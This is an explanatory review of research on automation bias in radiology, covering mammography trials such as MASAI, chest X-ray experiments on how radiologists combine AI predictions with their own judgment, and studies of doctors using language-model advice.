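In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign categories to 50 mammograms. Each came with a suggested category that the researchers attributed to an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists good reason to trust the rest. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

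| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the software's suggestion was correct, the least experienced radiologists did almost as well as the most experienced. But they were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice could lead to needless scans and biopsies. A hospital that looked only at the cases with correct suggestions would wrongly conclude that the software had closed the gap.

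The drop of up to 60 percentage points probably overstates the harm. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment compares wrong advice with right advice and doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. Also, an error of one category can be trivial (1 instead of 2) or serious (3 instead of 4).

A later study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), used a commercial product and its real mistakes. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with the AI software. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed. The median reader found 71 percent of these (about ten) alone and 39 percent (five or six) with the software.

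An eye tracker showed that readers' eyes paused slightly less often on these images with AI, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the researchers take this as a sign that readers searched less. They may have, but a 6 percent fall in pauses seems too small to explain such a large fall in detection.

The software's false alarms did not cause the same harm. Readers correctly cleared 39 percent of the healthy women it had wrongly marked, compared with 21 percent when they read alone. These experienced readers were misled when the software failed to mark the cancer, much as Skitka's students missed events that their automated aid did not flag.

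### The Swedish trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard method or to reading with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, describe how the AI method worked:

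1. The software gives each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist reads the images with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologist can see the score from the start, but first examines the images without any marks on them.
4. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologist then switches on marks that highlight suspicious areas.
5. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her for more tests, or refers the case to a meeting of two radiologists.

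The software also flagged roughly the riskiest 1 percent of women, and the radiologists were told to recall them unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years. Readers missed some of these on the earlier mammogram, while others grew quickly or did not show up on it. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. A programme can find more cancers by detecting harmless ones, so a fall in interval cancers is better evidence that it is finding dangerous ones in time.

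MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. This made sense because a method that does about as well with far less reading is already useful. The researchers chose a margin of 20 percent. The interval cancer rate was 1.76 per 1,000 women when two radiologists read the mammograms without AI, so the AI method would fail only if its true rate could plausibly exceed about 2.11.

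The final results in the table come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The earlier counts come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the numbers of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

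| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI group had 12 percent fewer interval cancers per woman, although the 95 percent confidence interval was from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The upper end is just inside the 20 percent margin, so the AI method passed, but the trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), called the 12 percent reduction a clinically relevant improvement,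 which is more than the data can support.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically clearer but harder to interpret. Sensitivity here means cancers found at screening as a share of those plus interval cancers, which was 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Chance may account for some of the difference. To the extent that it doesn't, the other group had similar cancers that were still undiagnosed when follow-up ended. The next screening round will probably find many of those, which would mean that screening with AI found such cancers earlier. Others might never cause harm, and finding cancers of that kind is overdiagnosis.

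The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring. Of the 76 additional cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, meaning they had grown into surrounding tissue. The AI group did not have more of the lowest-grade early cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that AI did not improve sensitivity for cancers that were not yet invasive, which was 90.7 percent with AI and 91.8 percent without.

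Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis. The trial also tested only one AI product on one make of mammography machine, in one Swedish region where most of the radiologists were experienced. It remains the only randomised trial of AI in mammography with published results, but less rigorous comparisons elsewhere also favour AI. In Germany, a study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and in Denmark's programme detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

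MASAI also can't show how years of working with AI affect radiologists, including whether they lose skill, a question researchers have studied in colonoscopy. The AI group's lead in cancers found grew from 20 percent after the first 80,000 women to 29 percent at the end. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to use the software and trusting it more. If so, growing trust went with better results in this trial, but it is also how people become complacent. Lång and colleagues warn that if studies show AI to be safe, radiologists may come to rely on it too much.

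### Why the results differ

In the main part of the experiment, 30 percent of the suggestions were wrong. The risk scores in MASAI don't have an error rate in the same sense, but their record for the first 40,000 women in the AI group shows how reliable they were. The table leaves out 306 women whose images the software failed to score.

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found at screening | Women per cancer found |
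|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,080 |
| 8 or 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

A low score was therefore almost always right. A radiologist who always trusted low scores would have missed six of the 244 cancers found in this group. The radiologists probably missed other cancers with low scores too. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this version of the software gave its top score to 87–90 percent of cancers found at screening, but to only 45 percent of interval cancers. The software and the radiologists tend to miss the same cancers, so AI helps least with the cancers that radiologists are most likely to miss. Updates may not change this quickly. In a Norwegian comparison, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of cancers found at screening,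 but still to only about 45 percent of interval cancers.

High scores were usually false alarms, since 13 of every 14 women with a score of 10 had no detected cancer. The Swedish radiologists recalled only one in seven of these women. Even in the extra-high-risk group, whom they were supposed to recall by default, they recalled only 38.9 percent. They often overruled the software, while the radiologists in the experiment had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. Frequent false alarms may have kept the Swedish radiologists critical of high scores. They got no such practice with low scores, so complacency is more likely there.

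Cancer is also much rarer in screening than in most experiments. Taib and colleagues' set had 40 cancers in 60 cases, whereas MASAI found about six cancers per 1,000 women. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as they did with hazards in the driving clips. In Diagnostic Imaging (2025), Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, makes the same point about screening. A risk score can counter this by showing a radiologist that the next woman has a one in 14 chance of cancer.

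Hernström and colleagues write that they designed MASAI to create a "beneficial bias", in which a high score would make radiologists look harder and a low score would make them less likely to raise a false alarm. This relies on the same readiness to be swayed that Dratsch and colleagues measured as a fault. Nobody yet knows how much the bias contributed, because the trial tested the whole method at once. Allegretto reports that Lång's team is now running the software on the other group's images so that it can compare how radiologists read high-risk and low-risk images with and without seeing the score.

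The form of the advice differed too. In the experiment the software supposedly gave a BI-RADS category, which was the answer the radiologists had to give, so they could copy it. In MASAI the software gave scores and marks, and the radiologists still had to decide whether to recall the woman. This fits the finding by Onnasch and colleagues that automation does more harm when it moves from analysing information to choosing an action. But the form of the advice can be only part of the explanation, because the software in the British study also gave marks and scores, and readers still missed more of the cancers that the software had missed.

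Double reading also gave some protection. About 85 percent of the cancers found with AI had a score of 10, so two radiologists read those images. The two readings were not fully independent, because both radiologists saw the score and the second could see the first one's conclusion. A second reader can catch a cancer that the software flagged and the first reader dismissed. But when the software gave a cancer a low score, only one radiologist read the images, so the cancers it missed got less human checking.

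### How a programme can improve despite automation bias

An invented example shows how both findings can be true of the same software. Suppose that 100 women in a screening programme have cancer, and radiologists reading alone find 75 of them. The software marks 80 of the cancers. With its help, the radiologists find 72 of those 80, but they come to rely on it and find only 8 of the 20 it doesn't mark.

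| | Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the software | 80 | 60 | 72 |
| Not marked | 20 | 15 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 80 |

AI would cut detection from 75 to 40 percent in an experiment on the 20 unmarked cancers, but raise it from 75 to 80 percent in a trial of the whole programme. Dratsch and colleagues measured how radiologists performed when given single AI suggestions, while the MASAI trial measured how the whole programme performed.

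The gain depends on how many cancers the software marks. In this example, radiologists are 15 percentage points more likely to find each marked cancer and 35 points less likely to find each unmarked one, so the two effects balance when the software marks 70 of the 100. If it marks only 60, the radiologists find 70 cancers with AI, fewer than they would alone. Software could fall below the break-even level after an update or a change of X-ray machine, and radiologists used to good performance might not notice. Hall reports that Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, therefore recommends that each hospital regularly test its software on a separate set of images from its own population.

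Automation bias still does harm in a programme that improves overall. In the example, it leads radiologists to miss cancer in seven women who would have been diagnosed without AI. If the radiologists had attended fully to unmarked areas, they would have found 87 cancers.

One result in MASAI may reflect such a loss. Radiologists found 31 invasive lobular cancers with AI and 40 without, although they found more of most other types with AI. Invasive lobular cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram. The difference could easily be chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite a study that does not support the idea that the software gives these cancers low scores.

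### Do the remedies work?

The simplest remedy is for radiologists to form their own opinion before they look at the AI result. Filippo Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, recommends this in the essay *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* MASAI only partly applied this idea, because radiologists saw the AI's risk score from the start but didn't see its marks until the end of the reading.

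The evidence is mixed on whether radiologists should see the software's output only after their own reading. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, cite research on older detection software in which a poor program did more harm when its output was available immediately than when it appeared afterward. In a newer simulation in Milan, the order made little difference. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and that the researchers secretly shifted 30 percent of the software's recommendations by one category. The radiologists followed the altered advice in 36.1 percent of cases when it came first and in 33.9 percent when it came after their own decision, according to a summary of *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*.

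Trainees who gave their own ratings before seeing the AI result changed few of them. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026) had ten trainees rate 223 breasts alone. Four weeks later, the trainees saw their ratings again, together with the AI result, and changed 9.7 percent of them. Of the breasts that two experts considered suspicious, the trainees rated 72 percent as suspicious at first and 82 percent after seeing the AI result, with no clear rise in false alarms. But no group took a second look without AI, and a second look alone might also have helped. The researchers also did not deliberately include wrong AI suggestions, so the study provides little evidence on whether reading first protects trainees from them.

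Studies of whether explanations help radiologists judge AI advice have produced conflicting results. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave 92 radiologists 15 mammograms with an AI suggestion for each breast. About a quarter of the suggestions were wrong. One group saw only the suggestions, a second could also open a heatmap colouring the areas that supposedly led to each one, and a third got measurements such as the density and shape of the finding as well. All three groups tended to follow the suggestions, whether right or wrong. But in the Milan simulation, heatmaps roughly halved the share of wrong advice that radiologists followed, to about 17 percent.

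The Milan study had only six radiologists, and they always saw the heatmaps in the last round, when they may already have grown wary of the advice. The researchers also altered the software's category but not its heatmap, so the heatmap may have contradicted the wrong category next to it. When software makes a genuine mistake, its heatmap is likely to match the mistake. In the larger study, a senior radiologist drew the heatmaps. Neither study therefore shows how well the software's own heatmaps help radiologists notice its genuine mistakes, and Pesapane warns that a heatmap can make a wrong answer more convincing.

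Warning radiologists about the limits of AI did little to reduce its influence on them. In a second experiment, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed some radiologists a video about the limits of medical AI, some a video about its strengths, some a mixture and some nothing. The AI's suggestions strongly influenced all four groups. This agrees with the 2010 review that found instructions don't prevent automation bias.

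Another proposal is to show how confident the software is, which Dratsch recommends in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). One case in the British study suggests that this may help with false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when reading alone. With AI, only two did, although the software had marked three areas. Its suspicion scores for them were low, between 10 and 35 out of 100, and may have reassured the readers. But when the software misses a cancer altogether, there is no mark or score to alert the radiologist. Doctors also have to weigh such scores correctly, which researchers have tested with chest X-rays.

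Experience seems to protect against false alarms better than against missed findings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested nine radiologists on 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels that can burst. Half the scans included a false alarm. The three least experienced readers were certain that the falsely marked vessel was normal in 19 of 30 ratings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with AI. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 with or without AI. Yet the least experienced readers gained most from the software, finding all the aneurysms with it and only 69 percent without it. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding they doubted, for fear of legal trouble, and changing the display would not solve that problem.

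Making radiologists more sceptical of AI also has a drawback. In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial with about 55,000 women in Stockholm, AI served as a third reader alongside two radiologists. DOTmed reports that the radiologists recalled 14.2 percent of women flagged by only one radiologist, but 4.6 percent of those flagged only by the software. Yet the software's flags more often turned out to be cancer. A warning against overreliance could have led the radiologists to recall even fewer of these women.

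### Letting software replace a reader

ScreenTrustCAD also tested whether software could replace one or both radiologists. One radiologist plus AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone found 2 percent fewer, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Both results met the trial's standard for non-inferiority. But two radiologists also read every woman's images, so no one depended on the software alone.

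A person also took part in every reading in MASAI. Jessie Gommers, first author of the trial's final results, told The ASCO Post (*Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*) that the method still needs at least one radiologist and that the trial does not support replacing radiologists. Lund University says many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported reading.

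Lång and colleagues mention a more radical option, in which software clears low-risk images without a radiologist seeing them. Their figures allow a rough estimate of the effects. Leaving the 30,464 images with scores of 1 to 7 unread would have cut the reading workload by about 81 percent compared with two radiologists, instead of 44 percent. Up to 253 healthy women would have avoided a recall, although some of them had reported symptoms such as a lump and would still have needed an examination. The programme would have missed up to six of the 244 cancers.

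The case for doing this rests on the shortage of radiologists and the limits of human attention. Lång and colleagues assume that a radiologist reads about 50 examinations an hour. At that rate, a radiologist would spend about 100 hours reading low-risk images to find one cancer. Bainbridge would have recognised this as a task that people do badly. Radiologists might find more cancers if they spent that time on women with higher scores.

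But six women would have missed an earlier diagnosis, and it is unclear who would be responsible for the error. Lång and colleagues say that leaving the final decision to a radiologist meets established legal requirements, but that the law and ethics of software reading alone are unsettled. If software read alone, nobody would be looking at the images, and a fault could affect thousands of women at once, as a single power cut stopped many of Waymo's cars.

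Having radiologists check a random sample of cleared images would not catch such a fault quickly. A one-in-ten sample from the MASAI group would have been about 3,000 images, with fewer than one detectable cancer on average. Even if the software began to miss five times as many cancers, the sample would contain only about three. Clauser's proposal, a regular test on a separate set of images, would catch the fault faster if the set included plenty of known cancers, especially hard-to-see ones.

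## Chest X-rays: do doctors with AI outperform either alone?

Before a hospital lets software read some scans alone, it needs to know what a doctor adds. In an experiment with 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, seeing the software's predictions did not make them more accurate on average, even though the software alone was more accurate than 78 percent of them. Many people expect a doctor with AI to do better than either alone, because the doctor can correct the software's mistakes and has information about the patient that the software lacks.

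### The experiment

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a study first issued in 2023, recruited most of the radiologists from companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and the rest from a hospital group in Vietnam. They read X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals under four conditions:

| | Without AI | With AI |
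|---|---|---|
| Without patient history | X-ray only | X-ray and AI probabilities |
| With patient history | X-ray and history | X-ray, history and AI probabilities |

The history consisted of vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It uses only the image and gives a probability for each of 14 findings. For each finding, the radiologists gave their own probability and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

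One group of 159 radiologists each read X-rays from 60 patients, 15 under each condition. Another 33 read X-rays from the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same X-ray. The remaining 35 read X-rays from 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The last two groups' readings show how the same radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray changes with AI.

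Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who could be wrong. The specialists had also seen the patients' histories, which put the AI at a disadvantage and probably made the histories look somewhat more useful than they were. The main results held under several other definitions of the right answer.

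### What the AI's predictions changed

The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity, in which something such as fluid or pus fills part of the lung, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The AI alone had a discrimination of 0.85. An ideal combination of its predictions and the radiologists' would have raised this to 0.88.

Patient history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4 percent. AI predictions did not significantly reduce it, and they added about 4 percent to the average reading time of a little under three minutes.

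Seeing the AI's predictions narrowed the gap between them and the radiologists' own probability estimates by 18 percent. Accuracy improved when the AI gave a finding a very low probability, but fell when it gave a middling one. Radiologists who had been unsure were more accurate with the prediction, while those who had confidently ruled a finding out were less accurate.

These losses need explaining. People who combine information correctly should not expect to do worse with more of it, since they can ignore the extra information.

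### How to combine two opinions

Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine evidence, and it is simplest in odds. A probability of 10 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is among people with the condition than among people without it.

Suppose 10 percent of patients have pneumonia, and a radiologist sees a faint shadow that is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. The odds of pneumonia rise from 1/9 to 6/9, a probability of 40 percent. If a blood test with a likelihood ratio of six then comes back positive, and its errors are independent of the X-ray's, the odds rise to 36/9, a probability of 80 percent.

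Now suppose that instead of the blood test, the radiologist has an AI that also puts the probability at 40 percent. On its own, the AI's prediction also has a likelihood ratio of six, but it is based on the same X-ray. If the AI responded only to the shadow the radiologist saw, the radiologist has already counted that evidence, and the probability should stay at 40 percent. A radiologist who multiplies the odds by six again counts the shadow twice and gets 80 percent.

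Usually the overlap is only partial, because the software detects something that the radiologist missed. The radiologist then needs the likelihood ratio among patients whose X-rays look the same to a radiologist. If that ratio is 1.5, the odds rise from 6/9 to 1, which is a probability of 50 percent.

Double counting can even move an opinion in the wrong direction. Suppose the shadow is more convincing and the radiologist puts the probability of pneumonia at 60 percent, or odds of 1.5. The AI again gives 40 percent, which is four times the average patient's risk and six times the average odds. A radiologist who treats this as separate evidence multiplies 1.5 by six and arrives at 90 percent. But software usually gives a higher figure for such a convincing shadow, so 40 percent is mild evidence against pneumonia. If, among patients with such shadows, a prediction this low is half as common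 in those with pneumonia as in those without it, the probability should fall to 43 percent.

### The two errors

Agarwal and colleagues fitted this kind of model to the radiologists' answers. The version that fitted best had two errors in it.

The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect. They gave their own opinion a weight of 0.88 and the AI's evidence 0.26, where 1 would mean using the evidence in full. The weight is an exponent in the formula, so the radiologists treated AI evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 as if the ratio were 6^0.26, or about 1.6.

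They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own. The table applies the estimated weights to the invented pneumonia patients and adds a case in which the AI almost rules pneumonia out.

| Radiologist alone | AI alone | Correct answer if the evidence were independent | Radiologist with AI, using the estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 80% | 53% |
| 60% | 40% | 90% | 69% |
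| 30% | 1% | 4% | 20% |

In the first row, the errors partly cancel, because giving the AI little weight limits the effect of counting the shadow twice. In the second, the radiologist raises the estimate from 60 to 69 percent when the correct answer might be 43. In the third, the radiologist's estimate is still 20 percent, although the AI has found strong evidence against pneumonia.

Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the losses by itself, because a radiologist who made only that error would still move in the right direction, just not far enough. The researchers therefore sorted the assessments by the expected effect of the second error, treating the AI as independent of the radiologist's own reading. In about a quarter of assessments, this should not have caused harm, and the average error fell by 9.5 percentage points. In 22.5 percent, it should have moved the radiologist the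 wrong way, and the average error rose by 4.2 points. In the rest, where the radiologist could overshoot, the average error rose by 3.2 points. Weighted by the share of assessments in each group, these changes nearly cancel out, which matches the overall result.

On average, radiologists lowered their probability estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that fear of lawsuits makes radiologists willing to raise a probability but not to lower it.

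*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people use AI recommendations, also found that people gave the AI too little weight. This seems to conflict with the mammography experiments, in which radiologists often followed wrong suggestions, and with an X-ray study reported by RSNA, in which doctors were right 85 to 93 percent of the time when the AI's advice was correct and only 24 to 26 percent when it was wrong. But a person can give AI too little weight overall and still follow it when it is wrong. Some of the difference in the doctors' accuracy may also come from the cases themselves, since X-rays that mislead software may be hard for people too. The form of the advice could matter as well, as in mammography, because Agarwal's radiologists saw a list of probabilities rather than a ready-made diagnosis.

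AI may also distract doctors from information that only they have. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examined chest X-ray readings with and without AI and patient history. Radiologists who saw AI predictions made less use of the history. Some of that drop is rational, because better information from the image leaves less for the history to add, but it was about 2.6 times what Bayes' rule would justify. Agarwal and colleagues found no significant evidence that AI made history less useful on average. Both findings can be true if the drop occurs mainly where history matters most, as the working paper reports.

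### Why some radiologists gain and others lose

In Agarwal's experiment, 48 percent of the radiologists were more accurate with AI. Those who benefit are hard to identify, so a hospital would struggle to give AI only to them. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed how 140 of the radiologists performed on 15 findings. Years of experience, specialist training in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who gained. The AI's accuracy mattered more, and its wrong predictions made the radiologists perform worse.

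Yu and colleagues also found a problem with the common claim that AI helps weaker doctors most. A radiologist who happens to read a few X-rays badly looks weak, and will probably do better on the same X-rays the second time, with or without AI. Weaker radiologists seemed to gain much more when the researchers measured skill and improvement on the same patients, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they used different patients for each.

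Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found a clearer pattern among all 227 radiologists by considering calibration as well as accuracy. Calibration is how closely people's confidence matches their accuracy. A radiologist who is 95 percent confident on average but right 90 percent of the time has a gap of 5 percentage points. Radiologists with smaller gaps gained more from AI than others with similar accuracy, and less accurate radiologists gained more than others with similar gaps.

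This makes sense, because people can't tell when to take advice unless they know when they are likely to be wrong. But the differences are small. A typical difference in either trait was associated with a change of 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points in the benefit, and average accuracy across the 15 findings was 90.1 percent without AI and 90.6 percent with it. Martin's results are correlations, so they don't show that training doctors to judge their own accuracy would help.

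Radiologists also differ in how they respond to AI in ordinary hospital work. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of the clots it flagged, while others accepted almost all. Overall, radiologists rejected 30 percent of the flagged clots at first and 12 percent by the second year.

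The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have become complacent. Agreement rates can't distinguish the two without an independent check of who was right. Patient mortality did not change while the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. That is reassuring, but a modest number of missed clots would probably not show up in mortality.

### Giving each case to the doctor or the AI

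Because the radiologists combined the evidence badly, Agarwal and colleagues considered dividing the cases between radiologists and the software instead. The software reads every X-ray first. If it tends to do well alone when it makes that kind of prediction, its answer is final. Otherwise a radiologist reads the X-ray, usually without seeing the prediction.

The best way to divide chest X-rays between AI and radiologists depends on how the cost of a missed finding compares with the cost of a radiologist's reading, about $10. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As the cost of a miss rises, the radiologists' share grows to 51 percent, and they should read most of those X-rays without AI. This division would lead to fewer costly errors than having radiologists read everything, and would save $4.90 per patient. If radiologists correctly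 combined the AI's evidence with their own, the best plan would send many more cases to a radiologist with AI.

Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have since argued in an editorial for giving doctors and AI separate roles. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Rajpurkar said in an announcement from RSNA (2025).

The calculation considers one finding at a time, but an X-ray without airspace opacity can still show a tumour or a broken rib. A hospital can leave an X-ray unread only if the software is reliable for everything a radiologist might notice, so far fewer than half of the cases might qualify. Rare diseases are a serious obstacle because the software has few examples to learn from. A condition that affects one patient in 10,000 would appear about 22 times in CheXpert's training set.

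The division also relies on the AI performing as well on new patients as it did in the experiment. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested radiographers with a model that had done well on X-rays of arms and hands in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 hospital cases they used. Its feedback generally helped the qualified radiographers when it was right and misled them when it was wrong. If a hospital had left such cases to the software, no one would have checked its errors.

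Liability is unsettled. Sánchez notes that a licensed doctor is an identifiable person who answers for a diagnosis, while responsibility for an algorithm is spread across its developer, the hospital and its users. Separate roles could make this clearer, because each case would have one decision-maker. But if the software flags a tumour that the radiologist misses, the patient's lawyer would ask why the hospital withheld the prediction, even if it did so to keep the radiologist's reading independent.

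Someone also has to check the cases that only software reads. Random checks work poorly for screening mammograms because cancer is rare, but they could work for common chest findings. Suppose software wrongly clears one X-ray in 100, and radiologists re-read 500 cleared X-rays a month. They would expect to find five misses. If the error rate doubled, they would expect ten. At the old rate, ten or more misses would occur by chance in only about 3 percent of months, so the hospital would probably notice the change within a few months. For a rare disease, it could take years.

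When software divides the cases, radiologists who know that they get only the uncertain ones may read them differently from how they read the mixed set in the experiment. Agarwal and colleagues left this question to later research. A hospital could first test the division on X-rays that radiologists still read, and compare the results before it leaves any to the software alone.

### What other experiments found

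*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measures differences in units of standard deviation so that studies of different tasks can be compared.

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
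| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The chest X-ray result fits the last row, since the AI was better than most of the radiologists. It is more discouraging than the first row because the radiologists did not improve on average with AI.

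Two tasks from one set of experiments show the pattern. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. When identifying birds, people alone scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Explanations and confidence figures made no significant difference on average. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. In those three, the combination did slightly better than either alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance, so there is still little evidence that dividing the work helps.

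The poor results may partly reflect how researchers run these experiments. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. The typical experiment had about 30 cases and no such feedback, so people had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

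When people got both explanations and feedback, people and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone, by 0.3 standard deviations. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. The first estimate is uncertain, and no study directly compared giving feedback with withholding it. Feedback is harder to arrange in a hospital, where doctors may not learn the right answer for weeks, if ever. Past cases with known outcomes could provide it faster.

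### Advice from language models

Large language models can suggest a diagnosis from a written description of a patient and explain it in ordinary sentences. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

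*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises this trial and two later ones with better results for the doctors.

| Trial | Doctors with AI, compared with doctors without it | Compared with AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024: diagnosis | No significant difference | AI alone scored higher |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025: managing patients' care | Higher scores, but more time | No automatic advantage |
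| Everett and colleagues, 2026: diagnosis, with AI as a first or second opinion | Better diagnosis either way | No automatic advantage |

These trials show that language models can help doctors, but not that a doctor reliably improves on the model. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

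In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial of doctors in Pakistan who had training in AI. One group could consult ChatGPT advice that contained errors, and the other could consult advice without errors. Sánchez reports that the wrong advice misled doctors despite their training. Like the mammography experiment with planted errors, this design has no group without advice.

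*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 46 doctors' accuracy with and without advice from a language model. They answered 70.8 percent of questions correctly alone and 82.6 percent with the model. Doctors switched to the right answer 64 percent of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, and resisted the model's wrong answer 65 percent of the time when they were right.

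Citations made the advice more persuasive whether or not it was correct:

| | Without a supporting citation | With a supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor accepts the advice | 34% | 77% |
| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor resists the advice | 92% | 35% |

This result fits Endsley's warning that fluent communication makes AI harder to judge. A citation should let a doctor check the advice, but many doctors seem to have taken the presence of a citation as enough verification.

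Double counting is probably a problem here too, and may be worse than with X-ray software. In most of these trials, the doctor and the model work from the same written case, so their evidence overlaps almost completely. A doctor who includes a suspected diagnosis in the question may also influence the answer, and then take a matching answer as confirmation.

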